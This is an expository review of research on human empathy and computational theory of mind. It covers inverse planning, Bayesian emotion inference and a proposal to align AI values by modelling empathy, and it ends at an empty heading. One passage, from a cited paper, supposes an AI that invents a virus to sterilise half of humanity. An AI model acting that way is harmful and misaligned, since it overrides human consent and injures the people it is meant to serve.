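# Building algorithms from observations of human empathy: how people read and share others' states, and what this can tell a machine about right and wrong

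## What human empathy consists of, and the proposal to build algorithms from it

Empathy means understanding what another person is going through, sharing their feelings and caring about them. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires, filmed stories and brain scans, and some computer scientists have tried to turn such observations into programs. A few of them hope to do more than build software that reads moods, because they think a machine that reasons as empathetic people do would also treat people well. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "empathy" means, since the word covers several things.

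Suppose a friend calls to say that she lost her job this morning. The listener may work out that she is worried about the rent and dreads telling her parents. This is cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone thinks or feels without necessarily feeling it too. The listener's mood may also sink because hers has. This is affect sharing, or coming to feel something like what another person feels because that person feels it. The listener may also want things to go better for her and start thinking of people who are hiring. Psychologists call this empathic concern, which is caring about someone's welfare and wanting to improve it. The labels vary between papers, but *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* divides empathy in much the same way as current theories do.

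The word "because" matters in the definition of affect sharing. A listener who is gloomy because their own morning went badly isn't sharing a friend's gloom, even if they feel just as bad. The reaction also has to fit the friend's state. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* gives the example of someone who responds very cheerfully to a friend who has lost all their money. People also cringe on behalf of a man who doesn't know he is making a fool of himself. In *The good, the bad, and the cringy*, Landmann and Böckler (2026) do not count this as empathy in the narrow sense, because the man isn't embarrassed. The observer is the person (or program) who judges a state, and the target is the person whose state it is. In this example, the people cringing are the observers and the man is the target.

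### Each part without the others

The boss who sacked the friend might have known exactly how she would take the news and chosen the most hurtful wording on purpose. That would be cognitive empathy without concern. Some psychologists argue that a bully who reads feelings well can likewise find a victim's weak spots. Romanova, Leigh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and affective empathy predict young children's involvement in bullying*, followed 4,660 British primary school pupils for a year and found little sign that bullies are typically like this. A one-point rise in a child's cognitive empathy score went with 27% lower odds of being a bully a year later, and a one-point rise in affect sharing with 39% lower odds. Earlier findings on cognitive empathy were mixed. However, the children rated themselves on statements such as "I can understand how the bullied child must feel", which doesn't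 test how well they actually read others' feelings. The skilled bully isn't typical, but the possibility of one is enough to show that reading feelings and caring about them are different things.

People can share another person's feeling without understanding it. Someone who walks in on a crying friend may feel low at once without knowing what has happened. *Individual differences in emotion regulation* describes a theoretical model in which reasoning about the other person's mind can contribute to affect sharing but is not necessary for it. People can also share a feeling without being concerned for the person who has it. *Empathic disequilibrium in two different measures of empathy predicts autism traits* separates concern for a suffering person from "personal distress", the observer's own discomfort. Someone who feels this distress while listening to a friend on the phone may mostly want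 the call to end.

Concern is the hardest part of empathy to find alone, since nobody can care about another person's trouble without at least believing that there is some. But that belief can be wrong in almost every detail. An uncle might calmly wire the friend money because he is convinced she is heartbroken, when in fact she hated the job and is relieved. He is concerned about her even though he has misread her feelings and doesn't share them.

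Researchers can measure all three parts in one sitting. In a test called EmpaToM, participants watch a video of about 15 seconds in which a narrator tells a neutral story or a sad one, such as one about losing a job. In the version that *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality* describes, viewers then rate their own mood, rate their compassion for the narrator, and choose the correct ending for a sentence such as "Phil thinks that…". A review by the head of the group that developed the test, *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reports no significant correlation between how strongly people share feelings and how well they infer thoughts. The measures are fairly crude. Sharing is measured by how much worse people feel after sad videos than after neutral ones, but personal distress would produce the same ratings. In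 Landmann and Böckler's version, amateur actors perform the stories, so the "correct" thought is the one the scriptwriter had in mind, and there is no real narrator who could confirm it.

Outside the laboratory, the three parts of empathy usually occur together. Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, prompted 246 American adults on their phones seven times a day for a week. When participants said that they had empathised with someone, they reported all three parts 75% of the time and a single part only 5% of the time. (They had studied the researchers' definitions beforehand, which may have nudged them towards reporting all three.) One part can also depend on another. Kanske, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The interplay of neural networks enabling social interaction*, plan to use stories, including one about a lost job, in which listeners have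 to infer the narrator's thought before they can share the feeling. A programmer who builds the understanding won't necessarily get the concern as well, because the 75% figure describes people, who already have all three capacities.

### Theory of mind, and two kinds of claim

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and other mental states. *At the heart of human communication* gives this as the term's general meaning. The term comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Cognitive empathy is largely the same capacity applied to a particular target. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled a panel of experts and recommended "mentalizing" for the capacity, "theory of mind" only for the folk knowledge used in exercising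 it, and "empathy" only for affect sharing. They would retire "cognitive empathy", and 85% of the panel agreed to replace it with "mentalizing". The older usage continues, including in the EmpaToM papers of 2026.

Another distinction is between descriptive and normative claims. "Most people would feel sorry for her" is a descriptive claim, one about what people feel, do or believe, and a survey could check it. "Her friends ought to help her" is a normative claim, one about what people ought to feel or do. "Most people believe that her friends ought to help her" contains an "ought" but is still descriptive, because it is about what people believe, which a survey could also check. Philosophers have long disputed whether descriptive claims alone can establish a normative one.

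### The proposal of Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio

In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2021), Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio hold that moral decisions require empathy. Hoping to make machines moral, they propose to study how the brain empathises and to "build algorithms from observations of empathetic thinking". Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine that makes its own decisions to act in line with human values. The paper is dated December 2021 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv two years later.

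The argument starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's definition, under which a moral statement must concern the welfare of society or of somebody other than the person judging. By this definition, capital punishment is a moral matter but choosing a red shirt over a blue one is not. If morality concerns effects on other people, nobody can judge an act without knowing what it does to them, including how it makes them feel. Moral judgement therefore needs at least cognitive empathy. The paper's claim that "All machines by default are psychopaths" refers to machines' lack of this empathy.

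The argument has a gap, because Gewirth's definition separates moral questions from other questions but leaves open which answers are right. "Employers should sack people by text message" bears on other people's welfare, so it counts as a moral statement whether or not one agrees with it. The argument also shows the need for only the part of empathy that the cruel boss already has. Following the neuroscientist Jean Decety, Gonier and colleagues list care for another's well-being alongside the cognitive and affective parts of empathy, and they grant that rules about such care might be enough to yield a moral code. They worry that the code would be too rigid to adapt to individual cases, which is plausible, but they do not test this.

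Gonier and colleagues propose studying brains instead of writing principles down, partly because they think the questions philosophers argue over, such as whether a rule is universalizable or whether to assess harm act by act or rule by rule, are too hard to pin down to help anyone who has to produce an algorithm. They also doubt that people consult principles much. They imagine an AI that calculates that humanity faces a 60% chance of extinction if its numbers keep growing at the present rate, and that 40% slower growth would avert the catastrophe. The AI therefore invents a virus that infects everyone and sterilises half of them. A utilitarian, who adds up benefits and harms, could defend this, but many people would find it abhorrent. Gonier and colleagues expect most of them to reach that judgment by picturing what the virus would do to themselves, their families and their society, without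 using any abstract concept.

They also cite two well-known experiments. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 study, participants gave another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In a study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan were much less likely to help someone in need if they were running late. In both studies, the situation influenced people's behavior more than their principles did.

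These examples are weaker support than the proposal needs. The virus example counts only against a crude utilitarianism. A rule against sterilising people without their consent would exclude the virus just as firmly, and is easy to state. The seminary students are a problem for the proposal itself, because a program that copied them faithfully would help less when it was busy. Gonier and colleagues anticipate a similar objection, that an AI is never late for a meeting and so there is no reason to study people who are. They answer that a morality without human idiosyncrasies would be cold and heartless. That may be true, but somebody still has to choose which idiosyncrasies to keep, and they offer no rule for choosing. They say only that the brain is the place to start if the aim is a machine that represents ethics "as an average human experiences it", and they concede that many people might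 reject that aim.

They want to find the brain's "grammar" of empathy, meaning the steps by which it gets from a scene to a decision, rather than a "vocabulary" that matches brain areas to experiences one at a time. They take this comparison from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. They guess that, as part of this grammar, the brain joins the group of neurons that stands for an emotion to the group that stands for a person.

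Gonier and colleagues' most definite advice to programmers is that recognising an emotional state from someone's expression is useful, but less useful than knowing the situation and reasoning back to the most likely explanation. The friend who has just lost her job, for example, may laugh while she tells the story, but anyone who knows about the loss will hesitate to take the laugh for joy. The advice comes from a reading of earlier projects, and they did not compare a program that uses facial expressions with one that uses information about the situation. For the learning itself, they favour cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while still learning what those goals are.

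### The GPT-3 pilot

Gonier and colleagues propose an experiment in which many writers each describe, in the first person, a hard moral choice they faced. Each writer then writes the story again, taking turns with a language model that has not seen the original. The model can ask questions, which should establish the context without stating the emotions. The score depends on how close the joint story comes to the original and how many turns it took, and the model learns from its scores over many trials. The researchers believe that a model that gets better at this task will also get better at representing human emotions and perspectives.

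They actually did something much smaller. They gave GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, two openings for each of three stories, one bare and one fuller or more emotional. GPT-3 wrote the rest each time, and they printed the results with a few comments. Nobody scored the continuations or gave GPT-3 feedback.

In one story, a child visiting for Christmas shoots a rabbit with a blow gun, is horrified, and apologises to a weeping grandmother. GPT-3 continued the bare opening with a narrator who takes the rabbit to the vet, finds it "pretty cool" to have hit something, and plans to get a bow and arrow. It continued the fuller opening with a narrator who is still ashamed years later. This does not show that the fuller prompt worked, because the experimenters had written the guilt into it by introducing the episode as a moment the narrator regrets and will never forget. The rules of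 the planned experiment would keep such guilt out of the prompt.

The story of the mouse is more revealing. A mouse runs across the carpet before dinner, a grandfather stamps on it, and the girl who tells the story is relieved. By dessert nobody seems to remember. Given an opening that dwelt on her fear and announced a death, GPT-3 had the girl cry, feel sorry for the mouse, and move on to the funeral of a friend's father. The comment underneath calls the attention to death "extremely appropriate" where empathy is concerned. By the planned yardstick it is a miss, since the real girl felt relief. With only three stories, the experimenters' ear for what sounds empathetic had already parted company with the storyteller's own account. (GPT-3 is long out of date, so none of this bears on what newer models can do.)

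Gonier and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 was reproducing patterns from old text rather than modelling anybody's emotional state, but they wonder whether the difference matters. They also ask "whose empathy" a machine should have, and don't answer. Emotional responses, they write, are more like a fingerprint than a generic feature. A machine without religious belief might pass for human today but fail in medieval Europe, even if its logic were just as sound. Their earlier appeal to the average human is not much help here, because no individual's emotional responses match the average.

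### What to fit an algorithm to

To build an algorithm from observations, a programmer usually collects recorded answers and adjusts the program until its output matches them. The result depends on who answered and what they were asked. For a video of the friend laughing as she breaks the news, the programmer could fit the algorithm to any of three kinds of answer. The first is what observers judge, and strangers who watch the video may say that she is coping well. The second is what targets report, and she may say afterwards that she felt humiliated. The third is what people call right or wrong, and a survey may find that most people think her employer behaved badly.

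A program that matched the strangers perfectly would be wrong about her whenever they were. One that matched her own reports would understand her, as the cruel boss does. One that matched the survey would reproduce the respondents' verdicts, including their prejudices, and might have no way of telling how she feels. Gonier and colleagues discuss an example of each. Elahe Bagheri and colleagues built a robot that watched players' faces during a memory game and learned which remarks tended to precede happier expressions, so it was judged by an onlooker's reading of a face. In the story task, the standard is the storyteller's own version. For Delphi, a neural network that another group trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, the standard is what people call right. The robot and Delphi appear in the same survey of "algorithmic attempts at empathy", but even if the robot read every face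 correctly, that would be no evidence that Delphi's verdicts were good. Delphi could also agree with every respondent without being able to tell whether the person in front of it was upset.

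## Experiments on how observers infer what another person believes and wants

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio advised programmers to start from the situation and reason back to the most likely explanation of what a person does. Cognitive scientists were already writing programs that work this way, using a method called inverse planning. It infers beliefs and desires by finding which ones would have made the observed action a sensible choice. In a typical experiment, people watch a cartoon figure move around a map and rate what it wants and believes, and the researchers check whether their program produces the same ratings. The program is judged against the observers' ratings, as with the strangers who watched the video of the friend who lost her job.

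### From an action back to a mind

An inverse planning program needs a forward model, which is a description of how somebody with given beliefs and desires would act. The model assigns each available action a utility, meaning the reward the person expects from the action minus the cost of carrying it out:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

A person's beliefs affect how much reward they expect from an action. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the café is shut expects only half the reward from walking there, but the walk takes just as much effort.

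People don't always take the best option, so the model converts utilities into probabilities, usually with the softmax rule:

P(a | b, d) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × U) over all available actions]

The left-hand side is the probability of action a, given beliefs b and desires d. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the action with the highest utility. With β near zero, the observer assumes that people act at random, and as β grows without limit, the observer assumes that they always choose perfectly (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019, *Theory of Minds*).

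The program also needs a prior, P(b, d), which is how probable each combination of beliefs and desires was before the person moved. Bayes' rule then turns the forward model around:

P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) × P(b, d) ÷ P(a)

P(a) is the total probability of the action, summed over every combination on the list. An explanation therefore becomes more probable when the action is more likely under it than under the rival explanations.

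Suppose a woman can reach tea nearby with 1 unit of effort or coffee further away with 3, and she walks to the coffee. She may prefer coffee, valuing it at 5 and tea at 2, or she may be indifferent, valuing each at 3. Before she moves, the two explanations are equally probable.

| Explanation | Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | Chance she walks to the coffee if β = 1 | The same if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
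| Prefers coffee | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Indifferent | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

With β at 1, the probability that she prefers coffee rises from 0.5 to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12), or about 0.86. With β at 0.1, the observer assumes she moves mostly at random and so learns very little from her walk, and the probability rises only to about 0.54. She took the same walk in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how rationally the observer assumed she was acting.

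The inference depends just as much on which explanations the observer considers. A third explanation, equally probable at the start, could be that she is indifferent but believes the tea has run out. She would then expect no reward from going to the tea, at a cost of 1, so its utility would be −1, compared with 0 for the coffee. The gap is 1 in favour of coffee, as it is for the coffee lover, so the chance that she walks to the coffee is again 0.73. Including this explanation lowers the probability that she prefers coffee from 0.86 to 0.46, the same as for the false belief. No value of β can separate the two explanations, because the utility gap is the same in both. Watching her for longer might separate them, because the false belief would no longer be a good explanation if she passed a full teapot and kept going.

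### The food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which people watch a hungry student choose between food trucks. In one scene, he leaves his office and can see a Korean truck in the near parking spot. A building blocks his view of the far spot, which may hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat at the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a program that only looked for the object he was heading towards would not identify it as his favourite.

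Their program applies the same procedure to a whole sequence of moves. At each point it determines what the student can see, updates his beliefs accordingly, and calculates the probability of his next step under each combination of beliefs and desires, with a small penalty for every step. The researchers chose the β that best fitted the participants' judgements. It therefore reflects how rationally observers think the student acts, which may differ from how rationally students actually act.

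In the first experiment, 16 people from a university subject pool watched these animations and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot when he set out. In the second, 176 Americans recruited online had to infer the locations of three food carts from the path of someone who could see them. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. When he looked north, walked on until he could see the west spot, then went back and ate at the north one, most participants put the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west, where it must have been closed, and the Colombian cart in the east.

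Baker and colleagues compared the full program with three alternatives. In one, the student always knows where the trucks are, and in another, walking takes no effort. The third has no model of a mind and uses a weighted sum of cues, such as whether the student is moving towards a truck. The researchers tested each program on scenes they had not used to tune it. The table gives each program's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

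| Program | What the student wants | What he believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row is expected, since a program that cannot represent a mistaken student cannot predict ratings of his mistakes. The third row is more informative, because removing the effort of walking ruined the belief predictions even though effort is not a belief. If walking takes no effort, a detour around the building is little evidence of what the student hoped to find there.

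The program based on movement cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, which is a problem for the claim that observers must be reasoning about a mind. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue program's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that they had to fit new weights for each experiment (10 for the first and 48 for the second). The cue program also did much worse on desires and on the hidden carts. Overall, the results favour the full model, but the belief ratings alone would not have been enough to choose between the two.

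The 0.91 correlation for desires is also weaker evidence of detailed agreement than it seems. The scenes in the first experiment fall into seven basic types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back". Once the researchers accounted for type, the program's finer predictions about desires no longer tracked people's ratings (a correlation of 0.07), though the ratings barely varied within a type. The researchers also left out five of the 78 scenes they had made, because no rational plan would have produced them. Those scenes could have shown how observers interpret someone who acts irrationally, which people often have to do in real life.

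Baker and colleagues make a claim about which judgements people reach when they see a given scene, not about whether the brain does these calculations. The program evaluates every combination of belief and desire at every step, whereas a person might guess the desire first and use it to work out the belief. The ratings also can't be true or false in the ordinary way, because the student is a triangle on a screen and has no real beliefs or desires. The researchers raise the related worry that observers may assume people are rational even in situations where people plan badly, and so misread them. The assumption will usually lead to correct judgements when people plan efficiently, as they may well do when they walk to get food.

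### Rewards, costs and infants

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed in 2016 that ordinary observers make sense of other people by assuming that people choose by weighing rewards against costs. They named this assumption the naive utility calculus, "naive" because nobody teaches it. It is an example of an intuitive theory, a causal model that observers use to reason about minds. It explains why observers can use a person's effort to judge how much they want something. A man who crosses the room for a biscuit might be only mildly interested in it, but one who cycles across town in the rain for it probably loves it.

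Infants are too young to use a rating scale, so researchers show them short animations and time how long they look, taking a longer look as a sign of surprise. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Gergely Csibra and colleagues in which one-year-olds saw a figure jump on its way to a target while a screen hid the ground beneath the jump. Observers infer that there was probably a wall behind the screen, because jumping takes effort and a figure with a clear path would have had no reason to jump.

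The second study, by Shari Liu and colleagues, isolates the role of effort more cleanly. The figure jumped a low wall to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. It had accepted one jump and refused one for each target, so counting its approaches would show no preference. Yet the infants expected it to choose the target for which it had jumped the higher wall.

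An experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik shows that young children can recognise a desire they don't share. An adult made a disgusted face at crackers and a delighted one at raw broccoli. Children who preferred the crackers still gave her the broccoli.

These results fit the naive utility calculus, but they are much coarser than the food-truck ratings. They show only which of two outcomes an infant expects, and many theories in which effort matters would predict the same. Baker and colleagues tested only adults, so their experiments don't show at what age children can make the same inferences.

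### How much a stranger cares about other people

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study how observers learn from a simple game how someone will treat other people. One player chooses between two ways of allocating points to herself and another player, who has no say. Suppose she chooses 3 points each over 4 for herself and 1 for the other player. She may care how the other player does, or she may just dislike unequal shares. Her next choice could distinguish these motives. If the options are 3 points each or 3 for herself and 5 for the other player, someone who only dislikes unequal shares would choose 3 each, while someone who only cares about the other player would give them 5.

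Their Utility Bayesian Model describes how an observer might learn from a series of such choices. In its simpler form, the chooser's utility is:

U = s × (own points) + o × (other's points) − e × (points behind) − g × (points ahead)

The weights s, o, e and g stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. The observer starts with a spread of probability over possible weights. After each choice, the model multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the softmax probability that those weights gave to the choice, and rescales so that the total is 1. (The model has a "temperature" where the formula above has β. One is the inverse of the other, so a high temperature means erratic choices.)

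In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and then predicted what each would do next. One character wanted the highest total for both players, one cared only about its own points, one tried to beat the other player, and one threw its own points away. Using only the self-interest and altruism weights, the model scored 5,811 on a measure of misfit where lower is better. A version that never learned scored 10,684, one that used only the character's last choice scored 12,058, and guessing scored 13,272. Stanley and colleagues also tried more than 15,000 versions in which observers sort people into a few fixed types, and the best scored about 8,470. Participants seem to have placed the characters on sliding scales instead of sorting them into types, at least when the characters were perfectly consistent and participants had plenty of time to watch them.

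One of the losing models started from the true mix of characters in the experiment and scored 17,381, worse than guessing. It was at a disadvantage because the researchers had fixed its starting point instead of fitting it to participants. Even so, the result shows that a program that starts with accurate assumptions about the targets can be a very poor model of the people watching them.

The second experiment shows a similar gap between real people. Seventy-three students played in small groups, taking turns to choose and to predict one another's choices. Their choices showed that most of them cared about a stranger's points, though they gave their own about nine times as much weight. They also disliked being ahead more than being behind. The predictors had initially expected the opposite. They were wrong about these choosers, but perhaps not about people in general, since earlier research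 usually finds that people mind being behind more. The students were playing for points and earning course credit, and it is easier to accept falling behind when little is at stake.

### Programs about what people think other people think

So far the observer has reasoned about a target who isn't reasoning about anybody. Everyday life is full of longer chains, as when someone avoids a bar because she thinks her ex thinks she will be there. Chandra and colleagues write such situations as programs in memo, a programming language built for reasoning about minds. In one of their examples, a man called Ali picks a bar after work. He likes good bars and dislikes long walks, which takes a single line:

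`Ali: chooses(b in Bars, wpp=exp(quality(b) - distance(b)))`

"wpp" is short for "with probability proportional to". The line is the softmax rule with β set to 1, quality as the reward and distance as the cost.

Now Zoe wants to find Ali but doesn't know where he has gone. The programmer writes a `thinks` statement for her and puts a copy of Ali's line inside it. The copy represents what Zoe believes about Ali. It can differ from the original, which is how memo represents false beliefs. Zoe then chooses a bar according to her chance of meeting him there, averaged over all the places he might be. If they meet, an `observes` statement updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, so she can infer, for example, roughly where Ali works. The programmer can nest `thinks` statements to any depth.

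The language also rules out some mistakes. A programmer might write that Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali is in, even though she can't know where he is. WebPPL, a more general language for programming with probabilities, runs the equivalent program and gives the result that the two are almost certain to meet, but memo stops with an error message. Chandra and colleagues argue that rules like this make memo itself a model of theory of mind, whereas the food-truck program models one application of it. When they rewrote the food-truck program in memo, they put the facts about walls and parking spots in separate code written in an ordinary programming language.

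They also try removing parts of the language. Three-year-olds who find a pencil in a sweet box tend to say that a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect a pencil too. Without `thinks` and `observes`, memo cannot express the friend's false belief. The nearest program gives the friend access to the real contents of the box, and it outputs the three-year-old's answer. The match is not strong evidence, because the researchers removed the part of the language that false beliefs require. Their case for memo consists mostly of worked examples, and they say that other languages may describe adult reasoning better.

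### When nobody has listed the possibilities

In all of these experiments, the researchers listed the possible explanations beforehand. The food-truck student could want one of three cuisines, and the hidden carts could be in any of 24 states. Bayes' rule divides probability among the listed explanations and gives none to any other, as the example of the woman who thought the tea had run out showed.

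Lists of possible explanations soon become too long to handle. Shum and colleagues asked 37 people to judge who was cooperating with whom in scenes of three hunters, who could each grab a hare for 1 point or team up to corner a stag and split 20 points. Even with three hunters, the number of possible explanations is unlimited, because each hunter may be reasoning about the others' reasoning to any depth. The researchers therefore considered only the shallowest arrangements, and they report that their model closely matched people's judgements. Calculating the best plan for someone who sees only part of the scene is also intractable in general, although approximations can work for quite large problems.

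Chandra and colleagues sketch a way around the first difficulty by having a language model write the list. In their test puzzle, Travis lives in San Diego and is visiting a friend at one of the University of California's campuses. He looks up where she studies and buys a plane ticket, and the question is whether he thinks she is at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, then made up a table rating how well each way of travelling suits each journey. It rated flying 5 for Berkeley and −2 for Irvine. A memo program then applied Bayes' rule and concluded that Irvine was unlikely. The answer is reasonable, but the list was obvious in this puzzle, and the table doesn't allow for the possibility that Travis can't drive and hates trains. Chandra and colleagues present the system only as a proof of concept.

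In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue that programs of this kind generally take people's beliefs as given and don't work out how they arose. The food-truck program is a partial exception, because it updates the student's beliefs as he looks around. But it starts him off with a roughly even spread of possible beliefs, regardless of what anyone may have told him about the trucks. In Gurney and Marsella's example, a woman sees a bag labelled "chocolate" after a friend she trusts has told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. To know what she believes, an observer needs to know what she has seen and heard, in what order, and whom she trusts. Gurney and Marsella set out a formal scheme for tracking this and a program that shows its parts work together, but they have not yet tested it against people's judgements.

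Real people have histories like this, and observers rarely know them in full. The friend who laughed as she said she had lost her job may have hated it for years. A person or a language model would have to add that to the list of possibilities before Bayes' rule could assign it a probability.

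## Experiments on how observers predict what another person will feel

Someone who has hated her job for years might be relieved to lose it, while someone who was expecting a promotion might be crushed. Psychologists explain such differences by appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event against what they wanted and expected. In appraisal theories, this evaluation produces the emotion, so an observer who knows only what happened doesn't know enough to predict how the person will feel.

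Observers can, however, carry out the appraisal on the other person's behalf. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this "third-person appraisal". In one of their examples, Bob hears that Sally has had a glowing performance review. He knows she wants a promotion, so he predicts she will be happy. If he thinks she wasn't expecting the review, he also predicts surprise. Bob may be wrong about what she wanted or expected, for example because she had already seen the review. He may also be wrong about what matters to her, especially if she comes from a culture with different norms about emotion.

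Observers also reason backwards from an emotion to its cause. Someone who finds a friend crying looks for an event that could have caused it. An observer who already knows the event can use the emotion to learn about the person, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. In an example from *The effects of physical emotion intensity and perceived emotions*, a man gets angry at an injustice, and observers may infer that he wants justice done and feels able to do something about it. On the same theory, someone who felt powerless would be more likely to be sad.

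### Seven kinds of inference

Ong and colleagues draw the observer's intuitive theory of emotion as a causal diagram. In the diagram, the outcome of an event and a person's beliefs and desires cause an emotion, which causes expressions and actions. They listed all 47 inferences about emotion that the diagram allows, removed 26 that reduce to simpler ones, and sorted the other 21 into six kinds. They added a seventh kind, counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different.

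| Kind of inference | Starting point | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | An expression or an action | The emotion | He is smiling, so he is probably happy |
| Third-person appraisal | An event, beliefs and desires, or both | The emotion | He has lost his wallet, so he is probably sad |
| Inferring causes | An emotion | The event | He is sad, so he may have lost his wallet |
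| Cue integration | Several cues, which may conflict | The emotion | He has lost his wallet but he is smiling |
| Reverse appraisal | An emotion, usually with the event | Beliefs and desires | The gift surprised and pleased her, so she wanted it and didn't expect it |
| Prediction | An emotion | An expression or an action | He is angry, so he may scold somebody |
| Counterfactual reasoning | An event and an emotion | What he would have felt or done otherwise | If he still had his wallet, he wouldn't be sad |

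If observers have a single theory of this sort, a program that has learned how events lead to emotions should also be able to infer events from emotions with very little further training. The same three researchers had tested this with a game of chance.

### The lottery wheel

In *Affective cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) showed 100 people stick figures spinning a wheel for money. Each wheel had three sectors of different sizes, worth, for example, $25, $60 and $100. When the wheel stopped, participants rated on nine-point scales how happy, sad, angry, surprised, fearful, disgusted, content and disappointed the figure felt.

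The researchers began with seven features of the outcome that might matter, and found that three were enough for most of the emotions. One was the amount won. Another was the prediction error, which is the amount won minus the amount the wheel would pay on average. The last was the size of the prediction error, whether it was good or bad news. For happiness, the equation is:

happiness = c₀ + c₁ × (amount won) + c₂ × (prediction error) + c₃ × (size of prediction error)

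The last term lets a shortfall count for more than a windfall of the same size. The researchers pooled the ratings of 690 people from three experiments and estimated c₁ at 0.0405, c₂ at 0.036 and c₃ at −0.015. Apart from the value of the money, each dollar below the wheel's average lowered the happiness observers predicted by 0.051 points, while each dollar above it raised predicted happiness by only 0.021. Observers apparently expect other people to be loss averse, as economists have long found them to be.

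Surprise and fear fit this pattern less well. In the pooled data, surprise also depended on how unlikely the win was and how much more the figure could have won. Only the amount won predicted fear. Near misses had a small effect. Observers thought stopping just short of the $100 sector would hurt about as much as losing $2.

In a second experiment, a grey square hid the result. The 122 participants saw the wheel and a set of sliders showing how strongly the figure felt each emotion, and judged how likely each of the three sums was to be the hidden result. The researchers predicted their answers by applying Bayes' rule to the equations from the first experiment, using the size of each sector as its prior probability. They fitted only one new number, for noise. The predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements. This is close to the practical limit of about 0.90, which is the correlation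 between the average judgements of two random halves of the participants.

This is good evidence that observers use the same knowledge in both directions, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is correct. The researchers had generated the figure's "feelings" from the first group's ratings, so the second group was working backwards from other observers' predictions.

Wu and colleagues tested reverse appraisal in a similar experiment, which Ong and colleagues review. In the story, a woman puts white powder into a colleague's coffee, the colleague lives or dies, and the woman reacts, for example with a look of surprise. Participants judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison, and whether she had meant any harm. A Bayesian program closely matched their answers, but it assumed that observers read her face correctly, which people don't always do.

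### When the face and the event disagree

The friend who laughed about losing her job gave her listener two cues that pointed in opposite directions. Ong and colleagues propose that observers combine an outcome o with a facial expression f as follows:

P(e | o, f) ∝ P(e | o) × P(e | f) ÷ P(e)

P(e | o) is the probability of emotion e given the outcome alone, P(e | f) is its probability given the face alone, and P(e) is how common the emotion is in general. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

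Suppose the friend is either happy or sad, and the two are equally common. Suppose also that 10% of people who lose a job are happy, and 80% of people who laugh are happy. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16 for happiness and 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36 for sadness, so the chance that she is happy is 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or about 31%. If 95% of people who laugh were happy, the chance would be 68%. The formula gives more weight to whichever cue is more reliable.

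The researchers tested the formula by showing 465 people wheels, computer-generated faces, or both, paired at random so that a big win might come with a scowl. The combined formula correlated at 0.81 with people's judgements of the pairs, against 0.73 for a program that used only the face and 0.69 for one that used only the outcome. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio had advised programmers that knowing the situation is more useful than reading the expression. Here the face alone did slightly better, though many of the faces were designed to look plainly pleased or displeased. When 150 other people saw words such as "yay" and "yikes" instead of faces, the outcome alone did better than the word alone (0.67 against 0.57).

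The words also revealed a weakness in the formula, which assumes that a word carries the same information about the emotion whatever has just happened. People who saw only "dang" rated the speaker's happiness at 2.66 out of 9. The rating for one winning spin was 8.18 without any word and 8.75 with "dang". The word suggested unhappiness by itself but made the winner seem even happier, presumably because people took it as a joke or an exaggeration.

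A more basic limitation is that a lottery can't produce guilt. The figure makes no decision, so it couldn't have done anything differently, and nobody else gains or loses when it wins. The equations have no term for decisions or for effects on other people. They also predict the same feelings for everyone who wins the same amount on the same wheel, whatever kind of person they are.

### Split or Steal

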